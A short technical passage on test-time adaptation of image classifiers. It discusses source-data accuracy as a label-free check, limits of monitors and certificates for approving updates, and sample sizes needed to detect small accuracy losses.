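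Measuring the adapted model's accuracy on those labelled source images requires no more pictures from the new site. Cygert and colleagues found that this source accuracy was the only one of their label-free measures that clearly separated damaged models from working ones. In Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues' tests on a changing stream of CIFAR-100-C, source accuracy was within 1.7 points of target accuracy for EATA, which had collapsed, but roughly 40 points too high for SAR and CoTTA, which were working. A sharp fall in source accuracy is therefore a good reason to discard an update, but high source accuracy is little evidence that the model is accurate at the new site.

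A reliable estimate of the adapted model's error isn't enough to decide whether to adapt, because the unadapted model might do better or worse at the same site. The monitor compares the adapted model with its past performance on source data, so under a severe shift it can raise an alarm even when adaptation is helping. Comparing the monitor's results for both models would be risky, because its assumption failed for an unadapted model. Ariq and colleagues' certificate compares the two models, but its bounds were too loose for it to approve any update to an image network.

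A small loss in accuracy cannot be detected from a few samples, even with labels. If adaptation lowers accuracy by one percentage point, as Tent did on slightly brightened images, and only one of the original and adapted models is correct on 5% of images, it takes about 2,000 labelled images for the loss to reach twice its standard error.
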